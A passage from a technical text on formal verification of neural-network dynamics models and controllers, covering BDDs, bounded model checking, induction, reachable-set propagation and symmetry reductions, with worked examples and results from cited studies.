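The tank example shows why the diagram can be small. If we divide the water level into 65,536 cells, a step with the pump on raises it by 0.2, or 13,107.2 cells. Away from the top of the tank, cell i can lead only to cells i + 13,107 and i + 13,108, so a list of these transitions has two entries for each cell. A BDD can read the bits of both cell numbers from the lowest up, alternating between the two and keeping track of only two small carries. It needs at most 27 tests for each bit position, so fewer than 500 in total. If we divide every cell in two, the list doubles in length, while the BDD gains at most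 27 tests.

The diagram stays small here because the level always rises by the same amount. If a learned model's output changes irregularly from cell to cell, the diagram grows towards the size of the list. In either case, the program still has to compute bounds for every cell and action. For the pole on a cart, with 100 million cells and two actions, that means 200 million computations. The BDD makes the results easier to store and search, but it doesn't reduce the number of computations.

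### Training a network that suits the diagrams

Designers can also choose a network with the structure that BDDs need. If most of its weights are exactly 0, each next-state bit depends on only a few current bits, and early quantification works again. The convolutional networks of Shi and colleagues have this kind of local wiring. A very narrow layer also helps, because it limits the number of possible next states. For example, if everything the model predicts passes through 20 binary units, it can produce at most about a million different next states, however large the state is, and the checker may not need a BDD to store them.

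Networks lose some accuracy under these restrictions, although the loss can be small on easy tasks. When Tang and colleagues replaced the smooth functions in a trained network with on-off steps, its accuracy at telling 0 from 1 fell from 99.73% to 99.22%. Lazarus and Kochenderfer describe the loss from binarising a network as slight, and suggest that faster verification may be worth the extra difficulty of training. Zhang and colleagues' binarised networks with at least 100 input pixels recognised between 71% and 88% of digits, but they were also very small, and most were given shrunken images.

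None of these figures measures how well a binarised network predicts a system's next state. Prediction is probably harder, because the network has to output numbers instead of choosing a class. A wrong high-order bit in a predicted position is a large error, and the model feeds that error into its next prediction. The safety proof for the water tank held only for errors up to 0.05 per step, so a slight loss of accuracy could make such a proof useless.

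## Can bounded model checking and induction handle an unrolled neural model?

Bounded model checking only needs a formula for the transition relation T, and a trained network already provides one. A SAT or SMT solver doesn't have to store T as a diagram, so it can accept a network far too large for a BDD. But each step adds a copy of the network to the formula, and the solver has to determine the phases of the units in each copy.

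### The unrolled formula

For a learned model f, a safety condition P and a bound of k steps, the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ s₁ = f(s₀, a₀) ∧ s₂ = f(s₁, a₁) ∧ … ∧ sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

The solver chooses the initial state and the actions. The copies of f share weights, but each has its own variables, including a phase for every ReLU unit.

Suppose the model of a pole on a cart has two hidden layers of 64 units. Ten steps then involve 10 × 2 × 64 = 1,280 phases, which have 2¹²⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸⁵. Most of these can't occur because the state has only four numbers. One layer can cut a region of states into at most 679,121 parts, so twenty layers in a row give at most about 4 × 10¹¹⁶ linear pieces for each sequence of actions, which is still far too many to check one by one.

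A solver that learns from conflicts can skip most combinations, as it does for circuits. But each choice has fewer consequences than in a circuit, because a unit's input is a sum of up to 64 outputs, and fixing the phase of one output usually narrows the sum's range only slightly.

As with BDDs, the formula is useful mainly when the initial states fill a whole region or the actions are real numbers. With one known initial state and two possible actions at each step, there are only 1,024 ten-step runs, and a program can simulate them all.

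### Why bounds help less at every step

Before searching, a verifier bounds the input of each unit. The search then has to branch only on unstable units, whose input intervals include both negative and positive values.

The water tank is an example of this over several steps. Its network is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), where x = s + 0.3a − 0.1, so the first unit is on when x is above 0 and the second when x is above 1. The level starts at 0.3. The intervals below treat the level and the pump as independent, so they ignore the rule that the pump runs only when the level is below 0.5.

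| Step | Level before the step | x | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | on | off |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 | on | off |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.9 | on | off |
| 4 | 0 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 | unstable | unstable |

For the first three steps, the bounds fix every phase. From the fourth step on, both units are unstable, so each step adds two phase choices for the solver. In the real model, the first unit does switch off if the pump stays off, because the level reaches 0 after three steps. The second unit never switches on, because the pump rule keeps x below 0.9. The solver has to consider that case only because the intervals don't preserve the relation between the level and the pump.

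Losses of this kind can compound. For example, a model might rotate its state, a point (x, y), by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. If both coordinates start between −1 and 1, the point never gets further than 1.41 from the origin. Interval arithmetic lets x and y each take any value in their ranges, so it bounds the next x, 0.71x − 0.71y, between −1.41 and 1.41. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.41 again. After ten steps, the interval runs from −32 to 32, which will leave many units unstable even though their phase is fixed.

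### Planning through a learned model with a SAT solver

Researchers in AI planning have run this kind of bounded search through learned models. A planner looks for actions that lead to a goal, so the goal replaces the bad state. Say and Sanner (2018), in *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces*, trained binarised networks to predict the next state in four small domains. They copied each trained network once per time step and gave the result to a MaxSAT solver. The solver must satisfy all the "hard" clauses, which describe the network, the rules and the goal. It also minimises the total weight of the "soft" clauses it breaks, which describe the cost of the plan. Without the soft clauses, this is a bounded model checking formula that requires the goal to hold at the last step.

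Each unit is a counting neuron that outputs 1 when at least p of its inputs are 1. Its clauses describe a small circuit that sorts the inputs, and the p-th sorted value is the unit's output. Say and Sanner prove that a solver using these clauses deduces the output as soon as the known inputs determine it. But if a unit has 128 inputs and a threshold of p = 64, the solver can't deduce its output until it knows at least 64 of the inputs.

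The networks were trained on 90% of 200,000 simulated transitions, and the smallest network with a test error under 3% was chosen for each problem. The solver ran on a laptop with a one-hour limit per problem. The table covers the harder versions of each domain.

| Domain | Units in each layer, from input to output | Test error | Steps | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a 5 × 5 maze | 29, 128, 128, 25 | 0.0% | 8 to 10 | 753 to 2,139 seconds |
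| Restocking a product, demand repeating every 4 steps | 8, 128, 128, 5 | 0.34% | 6 to 8 | 63 to 87 seconds |
| Keeping 4 computers running | 16, 128, 128, 12 | 2.97% | 2 to 4 | 24 to 1,562 seconds |
| Keeping 5 computers running | 20, 128, 128, 128, 15 | 0.98% | 2 to 4 | 359 seconds for 2 steps, unfinished for 3 and 4 |
| Cellda, a game of fetching a key and avoiding an enemy | 12, 128, 128, 4 | 0.65% | 8 to 12 | 145 to 576 seconds |

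The solver found a plan that works in the learned model for all 27 problems and proved 25 of these plans optimal. A version of the planner based on integer programming found plans for only 20 problems, although it was much faster on the easy restocking problems.

The number of units in the formula doesn't predict these solving times. The ten-step maze problem has 2,560 hidden units and took 36 minutes. The three-step problem with five computers has only 1,152, but the solver failed to prove its plan optimal within the hour. The four PowerPC assertions left undecided in the early circuit experiments also had fairly short formulas.

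These problems are also small enough for explicit search. The network for five computers predicts 15 bits, so it has at most 32,768 states. With at most 32 sets of computers to restart, there are at most about a million transitions, and a laptop could evaluate the network on all of them in well under a minute. A breadth-first search could then handle any number of steps. The experiments therefore show that the encoding works on networks of a few hundred units, but not that it beats explicit search. That would have to be shown on models with more state bits, which usually need larger networks.

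A plan that works in the learned model can fail in the real system. Say and Sanner tested each plan in the simulator that had produced the training data. If the plan failed, they added a clause that forbids exactly that sequence of actions and ran the solver again. With this loop, the planner solved 23 of the 27 problems within the one-hour limit. One Cellda problem needed two such repairs, which tripled its time from 197 to 592 seconds. A problem with four computers and three steps had needed at least six repairs when the time ran out.

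Five of the 27 problems needed repairs, including some whose networks were wrong on fewer than 1% of test transitions. This is probably because the solver searches for an optimal route to the goal, so it tends to use any wrong prediction that offers a shortcut. When the same formula is used as a safety check, a wrong prediction can produce a false counterexample, which a simulator will expose. A wrong prediction can also hide a real counterexample, and then the check reports that the system is safe and leaves no run to test in the simulator.

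Say, Sanner and colleagues later submitted the four domains as test problems for MaxSAT solvers (*Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021*, 2021), using 256 units in each hidden layer of the Cellda networks. They also note that finding a plan is NP-complete even if the plan doesn't have to be optimal.

For networks with real-valued states, exact search usually uses branch and bound. A verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and, if these are inconclusive, splits the problem in two by dividing the range of an input or fixing the phase of an unstable unit. It drops every part whose bounds rule out a violation. A planner can do the same with ranges of actions, dropping a range if even the best possible cost there is worse than that of a plan it already has. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning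 with Certified Neural Dynamics*, mention planning with neural dynamics among the uses of branch and bound, and note that such methods mainly certify the planning objective. Such a certificate concerns the quality of the best plan and doesn't establish which other states the system could reach.

### Induction on neural controllers

Researchers have tried to get full proofs for neural controllers by induction, using a hand-written model of the environment. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that alternates between bounded model checking and k-induction, increasing k until it proves the property or finds a violation. It solves the queries with Marabou, an SMT-based solver designed for neural networks.

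Their main example is Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Its input is 30 numbers, three measurements for each of the last ten steps, and it has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units. One property says that if conditions stay excellent, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. To prove this, it is enough to show that for some k, from any starting state, the network cannot go through k consecutive states with excellent conditions without raising the rate. The tool proved it with k = 2 in a few seconds. The opposite property, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions stay poor, needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours, although the formula had only 240 ReLU units.

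In this formula's environment, two consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, because the oldest set drops out and a new one comes in. The new measurements may take any values that count as excellent or poor. This environment is easy to encode, and the proof covers every real connection that stays within those ranges, but not connections that alternate between good and bad.

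For Pensieve, a network that picks the resolution of streamed video, Amir and colleagues proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes, the safety property that the network never prefers the highest resolution when downloads are slow and little video is left in the buffer. The proof assumes four-second pieces of video that each take between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The tool found a fault in their third case, DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to machines. When the queue holds five identical jobs, the network always prefers starting the second job to waiting, even if no machine has room for it. That result concerns a single decision, so it needed no unrolling.

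whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user supplies a condition with one adjustable number, and the tool finds the tipping point by repeatedly halving the range. For instance, it computes the most by which Aurora could wrongly lower its rate under excellent conditions. Each such search took a few seconds, but the result is a bound on one decision rather than a condition that holds from one state to the next. The bounds did show that networks trained on the same data to similar scores can behave differently. Some reacted to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and others to the measurements themselves.

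*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) includes an example script with an equally simple hand-written environment. Each of the two state variables may rise by at most 0.5 per step if the network's output is positive, and fall by at most 0.5 otherwise. Encoding this takes a few linear constraints per step. In a learned dynamics model, the environment is itself a network, so every step adds that network's phases, and a neural controller adds its own.

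### One step instead of many

Ordinary induction avoids unrolling because it needs only one copy of the transition relation. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, found that even this one-step check is difficult with a neural controller. With the network and the environment in one formula, the check timed out after an hour on every network larger than two layers of 56 units. Checking the two separately took seconds on networks with two layers of 1,024 units.

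Zhou and Tripakis link the two checks with an intermediate condition they call a bridge. A network verifier shows that the controller's behaviour satisfies the bridge, and an SMT solver shows that the environment then preserves the invariant. In their small example, a counter should stay between 0 and 3. The controller outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, which adds one to the counter, and 1 at 3, which resets it. The bridge "the output is −1 or 1" is too weak because it allows an output of −1 at 3, which would take the counter to 4. The bridge must therefore restrict the output according to the state. Their tool finds such a bridge by splitting the invariant into parts, here {0, 1, 2} and {3}, and bounding the output on each part.

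The one-step check is simpler in one respect for a learned dynamics model, because the network's output is the next state and no separate environment is needed. The check is whether any state in the invariant, combined with any permitted action, produces an output outside the invariant. This concerns a single evaluation of the network, which is the kind of problem network verifiers are designed for. For the tank, "the level is below 0.75" passes the check immediately.

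However, somebody has to supply the invariant, and a good one may have a complicated shape. In the model that turns a point by 45 degrees, "the point is in the square from −1 to 1" is not inductive, because the turn moves the square's corners outside it. A regular octagon around the square is inductive, since turning it by 45 degrees maps it onto itself. For a latent state of 512 numbers, nobody can guess such a shape from the dynamics. Splitting also takes far more computation, because cutting every dimension of the invariant in half produces 2^512 parts.

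### What IC3 would need

For circuits, IC3 and interpolation construct the invariant automatically. Neither whiRL 2.0 nor the method of Zhou and Tripakis uses them, and it is not obvious how to apply them when the states are lists of real numbers.

In a circuit, a clause such as "x₁ is 0 or x₃ is 1" rules out every state in which x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0. Over real numbers, the natural literals compare one number with a threshold. The clause "s₁ ≤ 0.3 or s₂ ≥ 0.7" rules out the box of states with s₁ above 0.3 and s₂ below 0.7. An invariant made of such clauses is the whole state space with some boxes removed. IC3 shortens a clause by dropping literals. Each dropped literal removes one of the box's bounds, so the clause rules out more states.

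This causes two difficulties. The first is that the algorithm may never finish. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, starting at 0, and the network computes max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which doubles x but stops at 1. The bad state is 1, and the system is safe because it stays at 0. If IC3 only rules out states that can lead to an error, it removes x ≥ 0.5, then x ≥ 0.25, then x ≥ 0.125, and so on without end. It finishes only if it guesses the stronger condition x ≤ 0. On a machine that stores x with eight bits after the point, the same search would end after eight rounds.

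The second difficulty is that there may be no suitable invariant made of boxes. For example, no finite collection of boxes is an invariant for the model that turns points by 45 degrees. The turned shape would have to stay inside the original and, because turning doesn't change area, fill it exactly. It can't, because the turn makes the boxes' horizontal and vertical edges diagonal. So no finite list of threshold clauses can separate a region around the origin from the bad states, although eight linear inequalities can. If the model also pulled points slightly towards the origin, enough small boxes would work, though a weaker pull would require more.

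Interpolation can produce such inequalities. When a solver shows that a set of linear constraints has no solution, it finds weights that make the constraints add up to a contradiction. The weighted sum of the first step's constraints is an interpolant, and it can be a diagonal condition like x + y ≤ 1.41. With ReLU units, however, the proof has a separate part for each combination of phases it considers, and the interpolant combines an inequality from each part. A proof with a million cases may give an interpolant with a million inequalities. IC3 could also run on the bits of a quantised network, where it is certain to finish in principle, but each query would contain all the network's arithmetic.

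### Propagating sets step by step

Recent tools mostly avoid case splits by approximating the set of reachable states. They start from a set of initial states, compute a set that contains every possible next state and perhaps some unreachable ones, and repeat. As with any sound abstraction, finding no bad state in these sets proves safety, in this case for the number of steps computed, but finding one is inconclusive.

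The approximation replaces the bend in an unstable ReLU with straight lines. If the unit's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output max(0, x) equals x/2 + d for some d between 0 and 0.5. The verifier allows every d in that range for every x, so the unit adds one bounded error instead of a phase. The 1,280 phases of the pole on a cart become at most 1,280 such errors, and the verifier computes the bounds with matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

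Keeping the term x/2 makes the bounds tighter than plain intervals. For the model that turns points, a tool that stores each coordinate as a weighted sum of the starting coordinates makes no error, however many steps it computes. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, likewise describes a set as a linear function of the starting state plus an interval for the accumulated errors. For network layers, it uses CROWN, an established method for computing linear bounds on a network's output. Only the interval loses information about how the errors depend on one another.

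Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with applying CROWN to all the time steps together. On a network with three hidden layers of 96 units over ten steps, DiffReach was about 100 times faster, and its sets were only slightly larger. The test used random weights, so it measures the method's speed but not how tight its bounds are for a trained model.

The looseness depends strongly on the system, as two larger tests show. For a swarm of six simulated drones, with 72 numbers in the state, the computed position ranges over 100 steps were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 random starting points. The computation took about 0.2 seconds. The drones affect one another only through a spring-like pull towards the centre of the swarm, so most of the 72 numbers have little influence on one another. In the second test, a robot arm with ten joints and 40 numbers in its state,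 each joint moves all the parts beyond it. The computed range for the arm's tip was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the sampled one, and dividing the initial set into 512 parts reduced this to about 1.4 to 1.5 times. Random simulation rarely finds the extremes, so the sampled ranges are too narrow and the true looseness is lower than these figures.

Errors grow with the number of steps, sometimes very quickly. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a drone with a neural controller to five times its original length, the bounds grew to infinity in 42% of runs. Splitting the drone's three tilt angles reduced this to 24%. In the remaining runs, the computed volume at the longest horizon was typically 18.6 times the sampled volume without splitting and 6.2 times with it. The computed sets stayed much more stable for their discrete-time learned model of the drone's motion, which computes each step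 in a single evaluation.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. Shen and Chou added a training penalty that grows with the size of the computed reachable sets. The resulting models predicted almost as well as normally trained ones, and their reachable sets were much tighter. If the designer controls the training, this may help more than a better verifier, because it reduces the errors in every later step.

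### Hundreds of steps

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) propagates sets over 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, of emergency braking to check whether a car stops before it hits an obstacle. One network renders the camera image for a given distance, a second estimates the distance from the image, and a third decides how hard to brake. Akinwande and colleagues call the first network a world model, but it only produces images. Two hand-written equations give the car's distance and speed. The braking network alone has 700 ReLU units, so an exact formula for 238 steps would contain 166,600 ReLU phases, not counting the other two networks.

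They divided the initial distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried several methods on each one, starting with random simulation to find crashes.

| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from an image generator that others had published | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from the new world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

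An earlier verifier had left 38% of the grey cells undecided. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the procedure had not yet reached. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour check would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

Unrolling several steps and bounding them all at once decided only three of the 6,536 safe grey cells. Propagating sets forwards, with some refinement, proved 2,759. The other 3,774 needed a combination of forward and backward search, in which the tool carries the set to an intermediate step and then works back from the crash states to show that a crash is unreachable. The tool tried unrolling only on cells that the forward methods, which take less computation, had failed to settle, so these counts don't show how unrolling would do by itself. But unrolling is meant to recover the dependencies between steps that the forward method loses, and Akinwande and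 colleagues don't yet know why it helped so little.

The state in this problem has only two numbers, and each cell of the grey benchmark took about a tenth of a GPU-hour to check on average. A state with four numbers, divided just as finely, would have 100 million cells and take about ten million GPU-hours to check at the same rate. Larger or less regular networks also take longer to check. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 colour cells with a small convolutional network estimating the distance, and 10 with an attention-based network of 1.73 million weights, although the larger network's estimates were more than twice as accurate.

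### Which guarantees are probabilistic

DiffReach and the braking procedure compute sets that are sound only for the networks and equations these methods are given. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their rendered images match simulated camera frames and state that no formal guarantee relates the world model to the camera it replaces.

Shen and Chou suggest covering the gap between a learned model and reality with conformal prediction, a statistical method. A designer measures the model's prediction errors on data it was not trained on and picks a bound that, say, 95% of the errors stay below. If new situations resemble the measured ones, a new error has about a 95% chance of staying below the bound. A verifier can then enlarge every set by that bound. The computation still guarantees what the sets include, but the conclusion now holds only with a certain probability, which shrinks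 as the steps add up. With a 5% chance of exceeding the bound at each of ten steps, the chance of exceeding it at least once could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, the designer would need a wider bound that fails only 0.5% of the time at each step, which makes the sets grow faster.

Other tools, such as GoTube (discussed by Shen and Chou), estimate reachable sets with statistical rather than formal guarantees. Simulating 100,000 random starting points does not give even a statistical guarantee without further analysis, because the simulated set is always smaller than the true reachable set. Random simulation is still useful for finding violations, and it found most of the failing runs in the braking study.

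## What is left of symmetry and partial-order reduction when a model has neither exactly?

Verifying a network over several steps would take less computation if one computed set could stand for many. In a lock or cache protocol, swapping two processes doesn't change the protocol's behavior, and independent actions lead to the same state in either order. A trained network usually has these properties only approximately. The differences may be tiny after one step, but the reductions are useful only if those differences stay small over many steps.

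### A symmetry that is slightly off

Let g be a transformation of states and actions, such as swapping two components or rotating a scene. A learned model f has the symmetry g if

f(g(x), g(a)) = g(f(x, a))

for every state x and action a. This property is equivariance. If g also maps initial states to initial states, it is an automorphism, and a checker can keep one representative of each orbit.

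Take the network for two identical tanks, which predicts that tank 1 drains by 0.1 per step and tank 2 by 0.1003. The initial states are (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5), and a state is bad if either level is below 0.2. We want to know whether the model is safe for three steps. A checker that trusts the symmetry sorts the two levels, so it stores only the run from (0.5, 0.8):

| Step | Stored run | Skipped run |
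|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6997) | (0.7, 0.3997) |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.5994) | (0.6, 0.2994) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4991) | (0.5, 0.1991) |

The stored run never falls below 0.2, so the checker reports that the model is safe. But the skipped run reaches 0.1991, which is unsafe.

After one step, f(g(x)) and g(f(x)) differ by e = 0.0003 in each coordinate. After three steps, the stored run and the swapped version of the skipped run differ by 0.0009. The checker can avoid the mistake by treating every state within 0.0009 of a bad one as bad. It would then report a possible violation here.

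In general, the margin depends on the model's Lipschitz constant L, a number such that two states at distance d always lead to next states at most L·d apart. Suppose the stored state and the transformed real state are d apart. The next step stretches this gap to at most L·d, and the imperfect symmetry adds at most e. The gap after k steps is therefore at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

The bound also holds if the checker applies a different transformation at every step, as long as the transformations preserve distances and e covers all of them. For e = 0.0003, it gives:

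| L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.030 |
| 1.1 | 0.0048 | 41 |

*Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves the same bound by induction for the gap between a learned model and the real system, with e as the largest one-step prediction error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes the same three cases. If L is below 1, the gap never exceeds e/(1 − L), so one fixed margin covers runs of any length. If L is 1, the margin grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if L is above 1, it grows exponentially. A growing margin can become too large to be useful, as a margin of 41 is for a water level between 0 and 1.

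For a proof, e has to be the largest violation over all states and actions. Testing the network on samples gives only a lower bound on e, but a network verifier can find an upper bound with a query that contains two copies of the network. Ten interchangeable components have 3,628,800 reorderings. Each takes at most nine swaps of two components, so the verifier can check only the 45 possible swaps and multiply the largest violation by nine. Rotations are harder because there are infinitely many angles, which the verifier has to cover in small ranges.

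Getting a certified L is often the bigger problem. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* estimates L from rollouts and describes the estimate as a practical monitor, not a certified constant. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a difference is a simple way to get a certified value, but the result is usually far too high. Three layers that can each double a difference give L = 8, and after ten steps the 0.0003 has grown to about 46,000.

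### Symmetry in the verification of vehicles

Tools for verifying vehicles already use symmetries of continuous systems. A car or drone often follows a plan made of straight segments between waypoints, and moving or rotating a segment should not change how the vehicle follows it. A tool that has computed the reachable set for one segment can therefore move or rotate that set to get the reachable set for another segment of the same length.

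*Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations* (Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues, 2019) presents CacheReach, which transforms the set of starting states into a standard coordinate system with the destination at the origin. If it has already computed a reachable set for the transformed starting states, it transforms the stored set back to the original coordinates. Otherwise, it computes the set and stores it. In tests with several aircraft, this saved up to 66% of the computation time.

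Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020), in *SceneChecker*, apply the symmetry to the plan itself, so their tool doesn't need to store or transform reachable sets:

1. It moves every segment into the standard position, together with the obstacles near it.
2. It merges all segments that now coincide into one abstract segment, which has the obstacles of all of them.
3. It computes the reachable set for each abstract segment. When the vehicle reaches the end of one, it may start the next from any state that some real turn could produce.
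4. If a reachable set touches an obstacle, the tool splits a group of merged segments in two and starts again.

The merged plan is a sound abstraction because it includes everything the vehicle can do on the real plan. If splitting doesn't help, the tool returns "unknown", and it never produces a counterexample.

For a car with a conventional controller on a plan of 520 segments, the established tool DryVR took 95 minutes alone and 4.5 minutes as part of SceneChecker. On a plan of 458 segments, Flow* took 73 minutes alone and 4.3 minutes with SceneChecker. SceneChecker needed only one reachable set for that whole plan.

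The researchers also tested a quadrotor drone whose neural controller has two hidden layers of 20 units. The controller's input is the difference between the drone's actual and intended states. Shifting the drone and its route together leaves this difference unchanged, so the controller is exactly symmetric under translation, whatever its weights. However, nothing in the network ensures symmetry under rotation. If the drone and its route turn by 90 degrees, the controller's tilt commands should turn by 90 degrees too, but the researchers found a case where they don't.

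They patched the controller by wrapping the network in two transformations. The patched controller is

h′(x, s) = β⁻¹(h(γ(x), s₀)),

where h is the original network, γ rotates and moves the drone's state x from segment s to the standard segment s₀, and β does the corresponding rotation on the commands. The network therefore only ever runs in the standard position, and the wrapper turns its answer back. The result is exactly symmetric, but it is a different controller, which may give different commands from the original on every segment that isn't already in the standard position. A safety proof for it applies only to drones that fly with the patch.

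| Segments in the plan | DryVR alone | SceneChecker, translation only | SceneChecker, translation and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| 458 | 46 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| 520 | 55 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The tool was slower with more symmetry on two of the three plans. When it used rotation as well as translation, all the segments merged into one at first, but that one had so many obstacles and possible starting states that the tool had to split it between three and seven times. With translation alone, the tool started with seven groups and had to split them only on the plan with 458 segments.

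In these results, the equations of motion are hand-written and only the controller is a network. The guarantee in the neural experiments is weaker than a proof, because DryVR estimates from simulations how far neighbouring trajectories spread. Sibai and colleagues also tried sound tools for neural controllers, but one needed up to 30 minutes for four segments and another produced reachable sets too loose to use. SceneChecker doesn't check that the symmetries its users supply hold. Sibai and colleagues verified theirs by hand, and left systems that are only approximately symmetric to future work.

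Later research uses symmetry to construct controllers. A grid-based method normally computes a reachable set for every cell and every command. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (Sibai, Huriot and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work for a ship whose state is its position and heading. Moving and rotating the ship can turn any of its states into any other, so one reachable set per command is enough for the whole grid, instead of a million with 100 intervals for each of the three state variables. The algorithm also groups cells from which the target and obstacles look similar, and first tries the commands that worked for other cells in the group. This changes only the order of the search, so the usual guarantee still holds.

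*Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) applies the idea to control barrier functions, which describe a region that a controller can keep the system inside. If both the dynamics and the constraints are symmetric, the function's value at one state also gives its value at the states symmetric to it. Both papers assume known equations with an exact symmetry.

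### Building the symmetry into the network

The designer of a learned dynamics model can also make a symmetry exact, sometimes by choosing the inputs. The motion of a pole on a cart doesn't depend on where the cart is on its track. A network that takes only the cart's speed, the pole's angle and its rate of turn, and predicts the change in each number, is exactly symmetric under translation. On the grid with 100 intervals per number, this reduces the number of bounds to compute from 200 million to 2 million. The search still has to cover all 100 million cells if the property depends on the cart's position, as "the cart never leaves the track" does.

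When components are interchangeable, the network can share weights between them to make it symmetric. Suppose a layer for two tanks computes px + qy for tank 1 and qx + py for tank 2, where x and y are the tanks' levels. Training can change p and q, but swapping x and y always swaps the two outputs. ReLU units preserve this symmetry because they apply the same function to each output separately. The result is still an ordinary ReLU network, so existing verifiers accept it.

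A ReLU applied to each coordinate of a vector does not commute with rotation. Applying it to (1, 0) and then rotating by 180 degrees gives (−1, 0), but rotating first and then applying it gives (0, 0). Rotation-equivariant networks therefore use activation functions that act on whole vectors, and a verifier for ReLU networks needs new bounds for these functions.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained equivariant latent world models on a limited range of orientations and tested them on the others. After training, their symmetry error was about 10⁻⁶, which is due to rounding. The equivariant models were equally accurate at every orientation, while the error of ordinary networks was typically 12.7 times as high at unseen orientations in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 times in a three-dimensional one. Over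 several steps, the equivariant model's symmetry error stayed below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the ordinary network's kept growing.

Equivariance doesn't make a model more accurate on the orientations it was trained on, and larger ordinary networks sometimes fitted those at least as well. In the three-dimensional task, the equivariant model's squared error was still 43% of the error from predicting no change. The real system must also have the symmetry built into the model. When objects lie on a table, gravity leaves only rotations about the vertical axis as symmetries, and a model symmetric under all rotations would make wrong predictions.

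The symmetry is exact if a verifier treats the weights and states as real numbers, but rounding can break it in the program that runs, which uses floating-point arithmetic. If L is 2, an error of 10⁻⁶ per step can grow to about 1 in twenty steps.

A trained model can also be patched the way SceneChecker patches a controller. For the two tanks, a wrapper would sort the levels, run the network and put the outputs back in their original order. The patched model predicts that the lower tank drains by 0.1 and the higher one by 0.1003, whichever tank is which. Its predictions are exactly symmetric but jump by 0.0003 when the levels cross, so a verifier has to treat the two sides of the crossing separately. Averaging the network's predictions over both orders avoids the jump, but the formula then needs two copies of the network for each step. For ten components, it would need 3,628,800 copies per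 step.

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) uses equivariance to estimate for how many steps a learned model can be trusted. The method calibrates an error estimate on one range of orientations, and exact equivariance extends it to the others without more data. If the model is only approximately equivariant, the method adds a margin with the same sum of powers of L as above, plus a term for the encoder, the network that turns observations into latent states. In 14 tests, the measured violation was typically 1.1% and at most 4.1%, over runs of up to eight steps in tasks where L was about 1.

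The estimate was never too optimistic in 50 tests, but Wang says the method audits the situations it samples and is not a global reachability guarantee. No published safety proof for a learned dynamics model seems to use an equivariant network to reduce the number of states, although nothing in principle prevents it.

Permuting hidden units can't replace a symmetry of this kind. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has (64!)², or about 10¹⁷⁸, arrangements of its weights that compute the same function, but none of them relates one state of the model to another. These permutations matter when comparing two trained networks, but they don't reduce the number of states to search.

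### Actions that almost commute

Partial-order reduction has no interleavings to skip in a model that updates its whole state at once, as a synchronous circuit does, unless actions are scheduled separately. For example, several robots might take turns to move, with one network evaluation per move, or a single agent might choose one action after another.

The water tank is an example with a single agent. Away from the top and bottom, one step with the pump on and one with it off together raise the level by 0.1, in either order. If we ignore the tank's limits and the pump rule, twenty steps allow about a million sequences but only 21 final levels, because only the number of steps with the pump on matters. A search that stores visited states automatically merges sequences that reach the same level.

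In a network trained on this tank, the two orders might end 0.0003 apart. Such small errors could give almost every sequence its own final level. A search that merges only identical states may then have to store a million levels, bringing back the state explosion that exact commutation prevented.

Fan, Huang and Mitra (2016), in *Approximate Partial Order Reduction*, address this problem. In their systems, a state has a numerical part and a discrete part, such as flags that record who has acted. Two different actions a and b are ε-independent if, from every state,

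- doing a then b gives the same discrete part as doing b then a, and
- the numerical parts after the two orders are at most ε apart.

With ε = 0, the two orders give exactly the same state. Unlike the usual definition of independence, this one allows one action to make the other impossible. The algorithm therefore considers every action possible in any of the states it has to cover, so it includes every possible run but may also include impossible ones.

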